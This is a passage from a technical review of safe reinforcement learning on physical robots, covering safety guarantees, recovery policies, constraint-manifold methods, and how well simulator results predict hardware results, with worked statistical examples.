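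With $\delta = 0.025$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = q = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the drone is safe with probability at least 0.875 if the commanded tilt changes by 1 radian in total. If it changes by 10 radians, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Longer flights need more changes of tilt, so the guarantee is most useful for short manoeuvres or for a very accurate low-level controller.

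The theorem doesn't require recorded flights, but an engineer would have to measure $q$ and $\beta$ on the real drone. That is much easier than measuring violations, because the engineer can command a few tilts in a safe space and see how well the controller follows them.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with 100 starting conditions for each setting of the low-level controller. Violations occurred only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tilt errors. This agrees with the direction of the theorem's prediction but does not test its numbers. The simulated drone's equations contain no random disturbance, so two slightly different tilts always lead to different states, and no finite $\kappa$ exists. The training also compared $\delta$ with the discounted cost divided by episode length, whereas the theorem uses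 the undivided total. In a 200-step episode with $\delta = 0.025$, limiting the divided cost would permit at least five violating steps, whereas the theorem permits an average of 0.025.

#### A sample of rooms

Hsu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to navigate furnished rooms with a camera. One policy steers the robot toward the goal, and a backup policy takes over when a learned estimate predicts that the robot will come too close to an obstacle. They first trained both policies in simulated rooms with random furniture, then refined them in a "Lab" stage, using rooms similar to the ones where the robot would work.

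The guarantee comes from the Lab stage. It applies to a family of slightly different policies, from which the robot picks one at random for each run. If $N$ Lab rooms are a random sample of all the rooms the robot may meet, then with 99 per cent confidence its average safety rate in new rooms is at least the Lab average minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/0.01\big)}{2N}},$$

where $K$ measures how far the Lab stage changed the family of policies. Even with $K = 0$, this subtracts about 20 percentage points for 100 rooms and 7 points for 1,000 rooms. Few laboratories have access to 1,000 real rooms, so Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms with realistic layouts.

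The resulting guarantee was that at least 70.8 per cent of runs would avoid a collision, and in new simulated rooms 79.4 per cent did. Hsu and colleagues then ran the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces with the backup policy active, and 26 of the 30 runs avoided a collision. A version trained only to reach the goal avoided one in 13 of 30 runs. The hardware results are good evidence that the backup policy prevents collisions.

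The results from the real rooms are weaker evidence for the guarantee. The theorem assumes that the real rooms come from the same source as the Lab rooms, but the Lab rooms came from a database of furniture layouts. A collision-free rate well below 70.8 per cent would have shown that the real rooms were different, without contradicting the theorem. A guarantee of 70.8 per cent also permits collisions in up to 29.2 per cent of runs, which might be tolerable for a slow robot among furniture but not for an industrial arm beside a person.

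#### Combining the methods

Dejavu accepts candidate policies from any training method, so an engineer could train them with SPiDR and use recordings from the robot to choose which ones to deploy. Dejavu cannot supply the first safe policy, but SPiDR with a heavy penalty could. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) already uses SPiDR in a similar role, as the cautious starting point for a policy that continues to learn after it leaves its training simulator. In its sim-to-sim tests, the policy reached near-optimal performance without violating the constraint during learning.

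## Learning safely on the physical robot

Zero-shot transfer deploys a finished policy on the robot. A policy that keeps learning on the robot changes between episodes, so a safety test of one version is weak evidence about the next. Every version tried during training has to satisfy the constraint.

### Problems that appear only on hardware

*Physical AI* points out that unsafe exploration can damage a physical robot or its surroundings before the robot learns a reliable policy. Safeguards therefore have to be in place from the first step of learning, and they have to come from prior knowledge, such as a controller that can return the robot to a safe state, a model of how it moves, or recordings of safe behaviour.

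Every episode also needs a reset. If a person takes 20 seconds to put a cube back on its mark, resetting 3,000 episodes takes almost 17 hours. *The Ingredients of Real World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues) lists the lack of resets among the main difficulties of learning outside an instrumented laboratory. Recent systems automate resets. In *ENPIRE* (2026), exceeding a hard limit on the robot's position or motion ends the attempt and triggers an automatic reset. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes geometric rules that keep the robot out of danger and a routine that replays part of a successful demonstration when progress stalls. A limit that triggers a reset detects a violation only after it happens, so the number of such resets is a safety result.

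When a supervisor catches a stumbling robot, the prevented fall appears in neither the training data nor the record of violations. Studies of safe exploration should therefore count interventions as well as violations.

The robot also changes over hours of practice as its parts warm up and wear. If it walks better after two hours, the cause may be a better policy or warmer joints. Rerunning the original policy at the end would help separate the two.

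Learning on a physical robot is also slow because the robot can practise only in real time. Most such learning therefore starts from a policy trained in simulation and uses algorithms that record each step and train on it many times.

### A recovery policy that takes over near a fall

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, paired the learner with a recovery policy on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg. Their method works as follows:

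1. The learner chooses features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency and where the feet land. A conventional controller turns these into motor torques.
2. The software checks whether the robot is close to falling. On the A1, the warning signs include a body height outside 20 to 30 cm and a tilt of more than 15 degrees.
3. If any warning sign appears, the recovery policy takes over and tries to bring the robot to a balanced standstill.
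4. A simplified model predicts what would happen if the learner took over again. Control returns to the learner only if the prediction contains no warning signs.
5. The learner loses reward for every step in which the recovery policy acted, so it gradually learns to avoid needing rescue.

In simulation, predicting 0.32 seconds ahead in step 4 reduced falls during training from 551 to 204 on a "catwalk" task, in which the robot learns to walk with its feet close together. With this prediction, the recovery policy acted 83 per cent more often, and the reward fell only slightly. On the physical robot, however, the computer could not make these predictions fast enough, so the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it took over.

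| Task on the A1 | Robot time | Falls | Share of steps under the recovery policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 41% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Four jumps in a row instead of two |

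These figures appear to come from one learning run per task. The two-leg policy had already trained in simulation. The other two policies started from scratch, but they worked on top of a conventional controller that could already make the robot walk.

The share of steps controlled by the recovery policy is as informative as the number of falls, because a robot that spends nearly all its time recovering will rarely fall but will learn very little. Recovery RL, an earlier method, also had no falls on the catwalk task before the first policy update, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6 per cent of the steps. The other methods could not complete ten attempts on the robot without falling, so Yang and colleagues did not train them on it.

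Yang and colleagues also had to run random policies on the A1 to adjust the protection's warning thresholds, and the reported falls don't include any that happened during this tuning. They trained a neural network as the recovery policy, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better on the hardware.

### Actions that cannot leave the safe set

A recovery policy lets the learner approach danger and then intervenes. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", instead remaps the learner's actions so that, in theory, none of them can break a constraint. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents the theory and the first test in which ATACOM protected a robot while the robot learned a fast task involving contact.

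Write each constraint as $k(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state. ATACOM adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, equal to the remaining margin, so that

$$k(s) + \mu = 0 .$$

The combinations of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The learner's action selects a direction along the surface, and the software converts that direction into a motor command. The method also makes the slack change more slowly as it shrinks and stop changing at zero, so it cannot become negative.

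Take a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s at distance $\mu$ from a wall. The learner outputs a number $a$ between $-1$ and $1$, where positive values mean "towards the wall". In the simplest version of ATACOM, the robot's speed towards the wall is

$$\frac{\beta\mu}{\sqrt{1+\beta^2\mu^2}}\; a .$$

With $\beta = 4$ per metre, the largest action toward the wall produces 0.97 m/s at a distance of 1 m, 0.71 m/s at 25 cm, 0.20 m/s at 5 cm, and 0 m/s at the wall. The learner can therefore try random actions without hitting the wall. Movement parallel to the wall stays at full speed, but the same factor slows movement away from it.

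The safety layer can make learning harder by distorting the robot's actions. In a simulated obstacle task, the robot with the smallest $\beta$ was too slow to reach its target in time. A larger $\beta$ distorts the actions less but requires more frequent commands. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ATACOM's safety layer hampers exploration, particularly early in training.

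Unlike a typical CBF filter, ATACOM does not solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it needs no backup policy. But it still needs a formula for each constraint and a model of how commands move the robot. An earlier version, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), separates the parts of the state that the robot controls from those it does not, such as the position of a moving obstacle, so safety also depends on predicting how the uncontrolled parts change. In a simulation with ten obstacles moving up to 1.5 times as fast as the robot, the robot reached its target without a collision in 87 per cent of episodes when the method was given the obstacles' exact velocities, and in 24 per cent when it treated them as stationary.

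#### A day of air hockey

In the hardware test, a KUKA iiwa arm with seven joints had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal. Twenty-one constraints limited the joint positions and kept the arm from hitting the table. In simulation, with an accurate model, 0.1 per cent of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because the controller issued only 50 commands per second and the arm followed them imperfectly. Violations generally increased when the model's value for the arm's top speed was too high, because ATACOM then issued commands that the arm could not follow.

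The policy scored in 87 per cent of simulated attempts but only 12 per cent on the real table. It was then trained on the robot for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot arm put the puck back after each shot. After 500 episodes it performed worse than at the start. By the end it scored in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional planner, though the planner hit the puck harder.

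Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues report that the largest violation during evaluation was close to zero. They evaluated the policy for 100 episodes once every 500 training episodes, so this result is weaker evidence about the training between evaluations, when the learner took more random actions. The experiment had no unprotected learner for comparison, understandably, since one might have driven the arm into the table. The experiment is good evidence that the arm can learn within its limits, but it does not show how many violations ATACOM prevented.

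### One constraint for every plausible model

ATACOM starts from a known model of the robot. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola and colleagues instead learn the model from data and account for their uncertainty about it. They call the method SBSRL. In each episode, it does the following:

1. It takes $M$ different models of the robot that are consistent with the data so far.
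2. It searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward that also keeps the expected cost within a slightly reduced budget under every model: $C_m(\pi) \le d - \Delta$ for $m = 1, \dots, M$.
3. It requires the policy to visit states where the predictions are still uncertain, so that the episode provides new information. If no safe policy can satisfy this requirement, exploration ends.
4. It runs the policy on the robot and updates the models with the new data.

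Suppose five models predict collision costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 30 for a policy, and the budget is 15. Domain randomisation, which constrains only the average, would allow the policy because the average is 13. SBSRL would reject it because the fifth model might be the right one. SBSRL becomes less restrictive as new data bring the models closer together.

The safety proof uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a function along with the uncertainty at each point. It requires enough models for at least one to be close to the real robot. Suppose a sampled model has probability $p$ of being close in any one component of the state. For seven components and 95 per cent confidence, the required number is

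$$M \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p^7)} .$$

This bound gives 382 models for $p = 0.5$, but about 30 million for $p = 0.1$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and find that far fewer models work in practice. Their simulated experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 models.

The hardware experiment used five neural networks, which the proof does not cover. A remote-controlled race car, receiving 60 commands per second, had to reach a target without hitting tyres. The set-up followed *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. Before learning began, a safe but slow policy supplied 25,000 recorded steps, or about seven minutes of driving. Vignola and colleagues then ran 75 learning episodes with each of three random seeds, and did the same for a version that constrained only the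 average prediction.

SBSRL achieved more reward than the starting policy while keeping the cost within budget throughout learning. The version that used the average had higher costs. The two versions started from the same data and differed only in how they handled the constraint, which makes this a rare controlled comparison of safe exploration on hardware. However, the published curves average three seeds, so a single episode could have gone over budget without being visible in them. An expected-cost constraint allows such episodes anyway.

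### How learning on the robot can undo earlier training

The dip after 500 episodes of air hockey has a general cause. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) investigates it in more than 100 training runs on three robots, with three seeds per experiment. A Franka Panda arm used camera images to pick up a cube, a Unitree Go1 followed walking commands, and a race car parked at a target. All three started with policies from simulation that performed worse on the physical robot than in simulation.

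The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A critic trained in simulation makes errors on the real robot. The actor then favours actions that the critic overrates. These actions take the robot into less familiar states, where the critic is even less accurate, a cycle that As, Tirumala and colleagues call a downward spiral.

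Their analysis suggests letting the critic catch up before the actor changes. To a first approximation, the error in each actor update is at most

$$\eta\, c\, q^{K} e ,$$

where $e$ is the critic's initial error, $q$ is the fraction of it that remains after each critic update, and $K$ is the number of critic updates before the actor changes. The actor's learning rate is $\eta$, and $c$ measures how strongly the critic's errors affect the actor. With $q = 0.9$, 90 per cent of the error remains after one critic update, but only 12 per cent after 20.

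| Design choice | Alternative | Result on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Update the actor once per 20 critic updates, at a lower learning rate | Update both together at the same rate | The alternative was unstable and failed to improve on any robot |
| Reuse data from earlier runs on the robot | Use only new data | Reusing data gave higher rewards on all three |
| Collect 5 to 20 episodes before changing the policy | Start updating at once | Waiting made learning more stable on the Go1 and the car, and was unnecessary on the arm |
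| Train first on 8,192 varied simulated robots | Train on 128 | Similar rewards in simulation, but the Go1 was less stable with 128 |

With the recommended choices, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes of training, including resets. The Go1's improvement is harder to interpret, because As, Tirumala and colleagues had deliberately limited the range of walking commands in its simulated training, and a policy trained on the full range walked well without further learning.

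The study measured reward but did not report constraint violations, and people reset the robots and intervened for safety. The study matters for safe exploration because a drop in performance can itself be dangerous. The air-hockey arm had ATACOM to keep it within its limits when its play got worse, but a walking robot without such protection might fall. A critic that estimates cost could presumably fail in the same way, by underestimating the cost of actions that were simulated inaccurately.

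### Which claims physical tests support

Papers on safe learning do not always train the policy on the physical robot. Mestres and colleagues prove that, if the starting policy is safe, their method satisfies the constraint throughout training with high probability. But they trained their humanoid and drone policies in simulation and ran only the finished policies on hardware, so the hardware experiments did not test this claim.

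| Method | Tested during learning on a robot | Tested only in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy (Yang and colleagues) | Few or no falls in 102 minutes on one quadruped | Predicting when to return control to the learner |
| ATACOM | Almost no violation in evaluation episodes during one day of learning | Wrong models of the robot's speed |
| SBSRL | Average cost within budget on one car | The version covered by the proof, and comparisons with rival safe-learning methods |
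| Mestres and colleagues' method | Nothing | Safety throughout training |
| Dejavu (Tangri and Calliess) | Nothing | Safety across repeated policy updates |

### Learning on the robot or deploying a fixed policy

The best argument for learning on hardware is that it exposes the policy to effects nobody modelled. Air flowed unevenly across the hockey table, so the puck drifted more on one side. The planner did worse on that side, while the learner adapted. Training on the physical Panda overcame errors in the simulated contact between gripper and cube. Physical learning is also the only direct test of whether exploration is safe under the robot's true dynamics. Yang and colleagues would not have learned from simulation alone that the conventional recovery controller was the better choice for the A1.

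Training in simulation and deploying a fixed policy is much cheaper, and most failures are harmless. With Yang and colleagues' method at its default settings, the simulated robot still fell 335 times while learning the catwalk. That many falls would be a serious problem on a real robot. A fixed policy is also easier to assess, because engineers can test it for as long as they need, and the results remain relevant while the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

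A fixed policy is the better default for tasks that already transfer well from simulation, such as walking on a flat floor. Learning on the robot is more worthwhile when success depends on contact or friction that the simulator reproduces poorly. The safety measures should then not depend on the learned policy performing well, since its performance may drop before it improves.

Engineers can also combine the two by letting the robot practise under protection in a laboratory, then freezing the policy and testing it before deployment. This confines exploration to a place where people can prepare for accidents. The approach does not help a robot that must keep adapting to wear or new surroundings after deployment, because that robot needs protection for as long as it learns.

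## How well simulated results predict results on hardware

Once engineers have frozen a policy, they can do much of the testing in simulation if simulated results agree with results on hardware. To measure this agreement, researchers run several policies on both testbeds and compare the scores, which usually measure task success. Some comparisons published in 2026 found almost perfect agreement, and others found very little.

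### Measures of agreement

Suppose policy $i$ has success rate $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ on the robot. The **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points $(s_i, r_i)$ follow a rising straight line:

$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}} ,$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The **Spearman rank correlation** replaces each success rate with its rank (first, second, third) and then applies the same formula.

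The **mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) weighs each ranking error by the real difference between the two policies. For $n$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf{1}_{ij} ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{ij}$ is 1 if simulation puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Zero is the best score. The "violation" here is a ranking error and has nothing to do with constraint violations.

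Here is how the three measures judge two simulators that each make one ranking error.

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Policy B | 78% | 75% | 30% |
| Policy C | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.99 | −0.37 |
| Rank correlation | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Simulator 1 reverses the ranking of two policies that are almost equally good, which hardly matters. Simulator 2 ranks a policy that usually fails on the robot above one that usually succeeds. The rank correlation is the same for both because it doesn't measure how much better one policy is than another.

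The other two measures can also mislead. A single policy far ahead of the rest can produce a high Pearson correlation even if simulation ranks the others in the wrong order. MMRV is small whenever the policies perform about equally on the robot, because it weights each ranking error by the difference in real performance. None of the three measures depends on whether the simulated rates are correct. Subtracting 20 points from every rate in the Simulator 1 column would leave all its scores unchanged.

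A high rank correlation is also weaker evidence when few policies are compared. With five policies, a random order reaches a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time.

### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether a method that outperforms others in simulation would also do so on a robot. They studied Habitat, a simulator used in a 2019 contest for indoor navigation policies.

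The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a room in three different arrangements and scanned each one to make a simulated copy. They then trained nine policies with different sensors and simulator settings. In each arrangement, each policy drove a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot on five journeys, three times each, and did the same in simulation. That gave 405 runs on each testbed. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

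A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), was lower for successful runs that took a detour.

With settings close to those of the contest, the Pearson correlation between simulated and hardware results was 0.60 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success rates on hardware varied widely.

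One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping, and the software measured the distance travelled as a straight line, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take shortcuts by driving into obstacles. Bump sensors stop the real LoCoBot on contact, so these shortcuts failed on hardware.

Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of motor noise. Turning off both worked best. It raised the correlation to 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success, and reduced the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order by SPL from nine to five out of 36. For example, a policy with a colour camera had scored 0.69 in the original simulation, ahead of a policy with a depth camera at 0.64. On the robot they scored 0.44 and 0.59, and in the corrected simulation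 0.42 and 0.58.

The improved coefficients are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same nine policies and room for which they reported the result. Turning off sliding is easy to justify independently, since the real robot doesn't slide, but turning off motor noise is harder to justify because real motors are noisy. The researchers suspect that their noise model did not match the robot.

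This flaw is particularly relevant to safety because it let policies touch walls without penalty, so they could earn a higher task score through behavior that a collision constraint would forbid. The team ended any run after 40 collisions to protect the robot, but published correlations only for success and SPL.

### Why the 2026 results disagree

Recent studies mostly test robot arms that handle objects. Many use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which, like GR00T, follow written instructions.

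Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) found the highest agreement between simulated and real results, using *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. They compared simulated picking with 752 real picking episodes from RoboArena, which pools robot tests from different places. Lu, Shen and colleagues (*WorldComposer*, 2026) and Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (*H2RBench*, 2026) also found high correlations, using simulated copies of their own laboratory scenes.

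Two other studies are less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with the same real tests. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares the simulated and real leaderboards of the RoboDojo benchmark.

| Study | What it correlates | Simulated scenes | Pearson | Rank |
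|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Policies on picking | Not matched to the real ones | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Lu and colleagues | Four learning methods at four levels of difficulty | Rebuilt from the real ones | 0.91 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Four learning methods on four tasks | Rebuilt from the real ones, with some friction values tuned | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | Five policies on up to nine tasks | Matched by task | 0.40 to 0.79 | 0.40 to 0.70 |
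| *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* | Nine models on two leaderboards | Only six tasks in common | – | 0.18 to 0.58 |

#### The choice of measure

The lowest value in the table, 0.18, is the rank correlation for maximum progress, the furthest point a robot reached in a task. A neural network estimates progress from video, so its errors may also lower the correlation. Calculating the Pearson correlation from the same published scores gives 0.75. This is much higher because one model, π0.5, is well ahead on both leaderboards, while the order of most of the others changes.

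Success rates show the same effect, with a Pearson correlation of 0.71 when π0.5 is included and 0.19 when it is not. Their MMRV is about 0.02, better than the 0.06 that Xiao and colleagues report. Whether RoboDojo's simulator appears to predict real results well therefore depends on the measure.

#### How much the policies differ

The MMRV is low because every model on the RoboDojo leaderboard except π0.5 succeeded in less than 5 per cent of its real runs. Ranking two of these models in the wrong order therefore adds little to the MMRV. For most models, the published percentages are consistent with 170 real runs each, which would mean eight successes for the second-placed model and three for the seventh. Chance alone could explain about half of the variation among the eight weaker models, and no simulator could predict that part.

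The low rank correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the simulator than it first appears. It does show that a simulated leaderboard can't determine which model is better when the models perform similarly and mostly fail.

Kim and colleagues had an easier comparison in this respect, because newer policies in their benchmark were clearly better than older ones. But the size of the difference depended on how instructions were worded. In simulation, an older model, π0, came within one percentage point of π0.5 when instructions used phrases common in the policies' training data, but the gap was 14 points with other phrases. The wording of a benchmark's instructions can therefore change how widely policies' scores vary, which affects the correlation between simulated and hardware results.

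#### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Xiao and colleagues calculated one correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. The four tasks were putting a mug on a plate, stacking bowls, putting toys in a box and fitting a toy donut onto a peg. In simulation, the average success rate was 65 per cent for the mug and 13 per cent for the donut. Differences between tasks account for about 73 per cent of the variation in simulated success.

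A simulator that reproduced the difficulty of each task perfectly but ranked the methods within each task at random would still produce a pooled correlation of about 0.73, if the real results had the same spread. The reported correlation is 0.89, so the simulator probably does predict some of the differences between methods, but less well than a reader would assume from 0.89 alone.

A similar check supports the result from Lu and colleagues. They tested four methods in familiar conditions, in a new scene, with new objects, and with both changes. In each setting, the methods rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot when their results are averaged over three tasks, apart from one tie.

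Simulated success rates were too high for folding cloth in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 19 percentage points, and too low for opening a microwave, by about 13 points. These errors partly cancel when results are averaged over tasks. Without the averaging, the correlation over all 48 results falls from 0.91 to about 0.80, although some of that drop comes from having only 20 real trials per result.

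#### Tasks and scenes

A simulated copy of the test scene removes many differences that could change a ranking. Kadian and colleagues found that deleting 5 per cent of the triangles in their scanned room reduced the correlation by 23 per cent. Yet Kim and colleagues got their highest correlation using scenes that did not match the real ones at all. One plausible reason is that this correlation was for picking, a simple task in which the simulated robot only has to grasp an object and lift it 1 cm. For opening and closing drawers and doors, where they had fewer real episodes, the correlations were positive but less certain.

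Contact makes hardware results harder to predict from simulation. On the six tasks common to both RoboDojo leaderboards, progress transferred fairly well for filling a pen holder and worse for hanging mugs and inserting tubes. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* attributes the larger gaps to precise alignment and complex contact. In simulation, the models did best on precision tasks, the kind that transferred worst.

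A simulator can predict real results well under some changes and poorly under others. In *A Practical Recipe*, a simulator called VLA-Arena ranked five policies in the same order as the real results when the wording of the instructions changed. When lighting and image quality changed, its rank correlation with the real results was zero. Both results may be partly due to chance, since there were only five policies, but they are a good reason not to summarise a simulator with one number.

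#### Whether both testbeds ran the same policy

Lu and colleagues trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, then tested each set in the setting where it was trained. Xiao and colleagues also trained separate policies for simulation and hardware. Their correlations show that a learning method that works well in simulation tends to work well on the robot. An engineer who wants to move a trained network from simulation to hardware needs evidence from tests of the same network in both. Kadian and colleagues ran such tests, and Kim and colleagues compared simulated and real results for the same released models.

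Adapting a policy to the simulator can improve agreement between simulated and real results. In *A Practical Recipe*, fine-tuning each policy on a few simulated demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation for REALM, the best of the three simulators, from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' responses to changed conditions in simulation were less realistic than before fine-tuning, probably because the policies had memorised the simulated tasks. As with Habitat, the researchers chose the best number of demonstrations using the same real results they used to score it.

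### Simulators learned from video

Some simulators contain no equations of motion. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will see next, given recent images and the robot's commands. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built one in two stages:

1. One network learns to compress each camera image into a small array of numbers and to reconstruct the image from it.
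2. A second network learns to predict the next array from the previous arrays and commands.

To test a policy, the software gives it a predicted image, takes the policy's command, predicts the next image, and repeats. Each prediction feeds into the next, so small errors could build up. Wang, Syed and colleagues therefore added noise to the earlier images during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect inputs. Their model runs for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on one consumer graphics card.

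This approach is attractive for materials that are hard to model by hand. The researchers tested a two-armed robot on tasks that included routing a rope and sweeping a pile of small objects. They report a strong correlation between policies' performance in the world model and on the robot, across several tasks and stages of training. Including early stages makes a high correlation easier to reach, because half-trained policies are usually much worse than finished ones. Comparing policies across stages is still right for choosing which stage to deploy.

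A learned world model is less suited to counting constraint violations. It produces images, so software has to infer distances from them and cannot measure force or torque directly. At 15 images per second, the images are 67 ms apart, so a hard impact, which may last 10 ms, can fall between two of them. The model may also be least accurate during accidents, because its training recordings probably contain few of them.

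### From task success to constraint violations

All of these correlations are for task success or progress. They do not show how well simulation predicts safety, because a policy can complete its task and still break a constraint on the way, as GR00T did in most of its simulated runs with the microwave.

A correlation between simulated and real violation rates would be closer to what a safety engineer needs, but it would answer only part of the question. Suppose a robot may violate its constraint in at most 10 per cent of episodes, and five policies give these results.

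| Policy | Episodes with a violation in simulation | Episodes with a violation on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 11% |
| B | 2% | 12% |
| C | 3% | 13% |
| D | 4% | 14% |
| E | 5% | 15% |

Both correlations are exactly 1 and the MMRV is zero. Policy A is the safest both in simulation and on the robot. But every policy stays well within the limit in simulation and breaks it on the robot.

A simulator can also predict violation rates accurately but rank policies poorly. Suppose five policies all violate the constraint in 2.0 to 2.4 per cent of episodes on both testbeds, but their order in simulation is unrelated to their order on hardware. The correlation may then be zero, which makes the simulator useless for choosing between the policies, but it still correctly predicts that all five meet the limit.

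Policy rankings are often more robust than success rates. *A Practical Recipe* replaced a simulated banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a hotdog, and the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. This is reassuring for someone choosing a policy, but an incidental choice of object can still change the answer when checking whether a policy meets a limit.

Simulated success rates can differ greatly from real ones even when the two are highly correlated. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the SmolVLA policy folded an unfamiliar cloth in a new scene in 38 per cent of simulated runs and 5 per cent of real ones. Another policy, π0, set out unfamiliar tableware in a new scene in 51 per cent of simulated runs and 85 per cent of real ones. Averaged over all 48 results, success was 54 per cent in simulation and 52 per cent on hardware, so a small average difference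 can hide large errors on individual tasks.

#### A humanoid with a correlation of 0.999

Muraccioli and colleagues tested two safety filters on the H1 humanoid, both in simulation and on the robot. The policy alone produced 3.14 total violations per second in simulation and 10.04 on the robot. With either filter, the simulated rate was 0, but the rates on the robot were 0.80 with one and 1.32 with the other. The Pearson correlation between the simulated and hardware rates across the three conditions is 0.999.

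Three controllers are far too few to estimate a correlation, but they are enough to show that a high correlation guarantees little about the accuracy of simulated violation rates. Both filters reduced violations on hardware, as they had in simulation, but did not eliminate them as the simulated results predicted. The unfiltered policy's violation rate on hardware was three times its simulated rate.

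The correlation for joint speed alone is undefined, because all three simulated violation rates were zero, which makes the formula's denominator zero. This will be common in safety work, because engineers keep improving a controller until its simulated violations disappear. They then can't calculate the correlation at the stage when they want to know whether the robot is safe.

#### What a safety comparison should report

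For a limit on violations, the most useful quantity is the signed error $r_i - s_i$, the real violation rate minus the simulated one. A positive error means the simulator underestimated the violation rate. For each task, a study should report the largest signed error, the average, and the number of policies that met the limit in simulation but broke it on the robot. In the example with five policies, the largest error is 10 percentage points, and all five policies met the limit only in simulation.

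Adding the average error to every simulated rate corrects the simulator well only if the error is about the same for every policy. In the example it is exactly the same, but in practice it often varies. With Habitat's original settings, the simulated SPL was between 0.16 too low and 0.25 too high, depending on the policy. Further training could also make the correction out of date, since a policy may increasingly exploit a flaw in the simulator. A correction based on gentle policies would then be too small for an aggressive one.

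Rare violations are also hard to compare. A policy that violates its constraint in 1 per cent of episodes has an 82 per cent chance of showing no violation in 20 real trials, the number Lu and colleagues ran for each result. If most policies record zero violations, their ranking on hardware depends largely on luck. Researchers could instead compare a quantity that every run produces, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle or the highest contact force. This needs fewer trials, but if simulation and hardware agree on typical runs, they may still disagree on the worst ones.

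Simulation can also identify dangerous conditions even when the rates it predicts are wrong. *A Practical Recipe* scores how much each kind of change hurts a policy, from 0 for the least harmful to 1 for the most harmful.

| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Layout of the objects | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
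| Unfamiliar objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

REALM would have correctly led an engineer to concentrate hardware tests on unfamiliar objects. VLA-Arena would have led the same engineer to concentrate on layout and underestimate the most harmful change. These figures cover task failures, but researchers could make the same comparison for collisions, falls or excessive force. For a safety test, knowing where violations are most likely may be more useful than knowing which policy ranks first.

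## How many hardware trials a safety claim needs

Hardware trials are needed to establish how often a new policy will break its constraint on the robot, even if simulation and hardware agreed well in past tests. The rarer the violations are supposed to be, the more trials are needed.

### Trials without a violation

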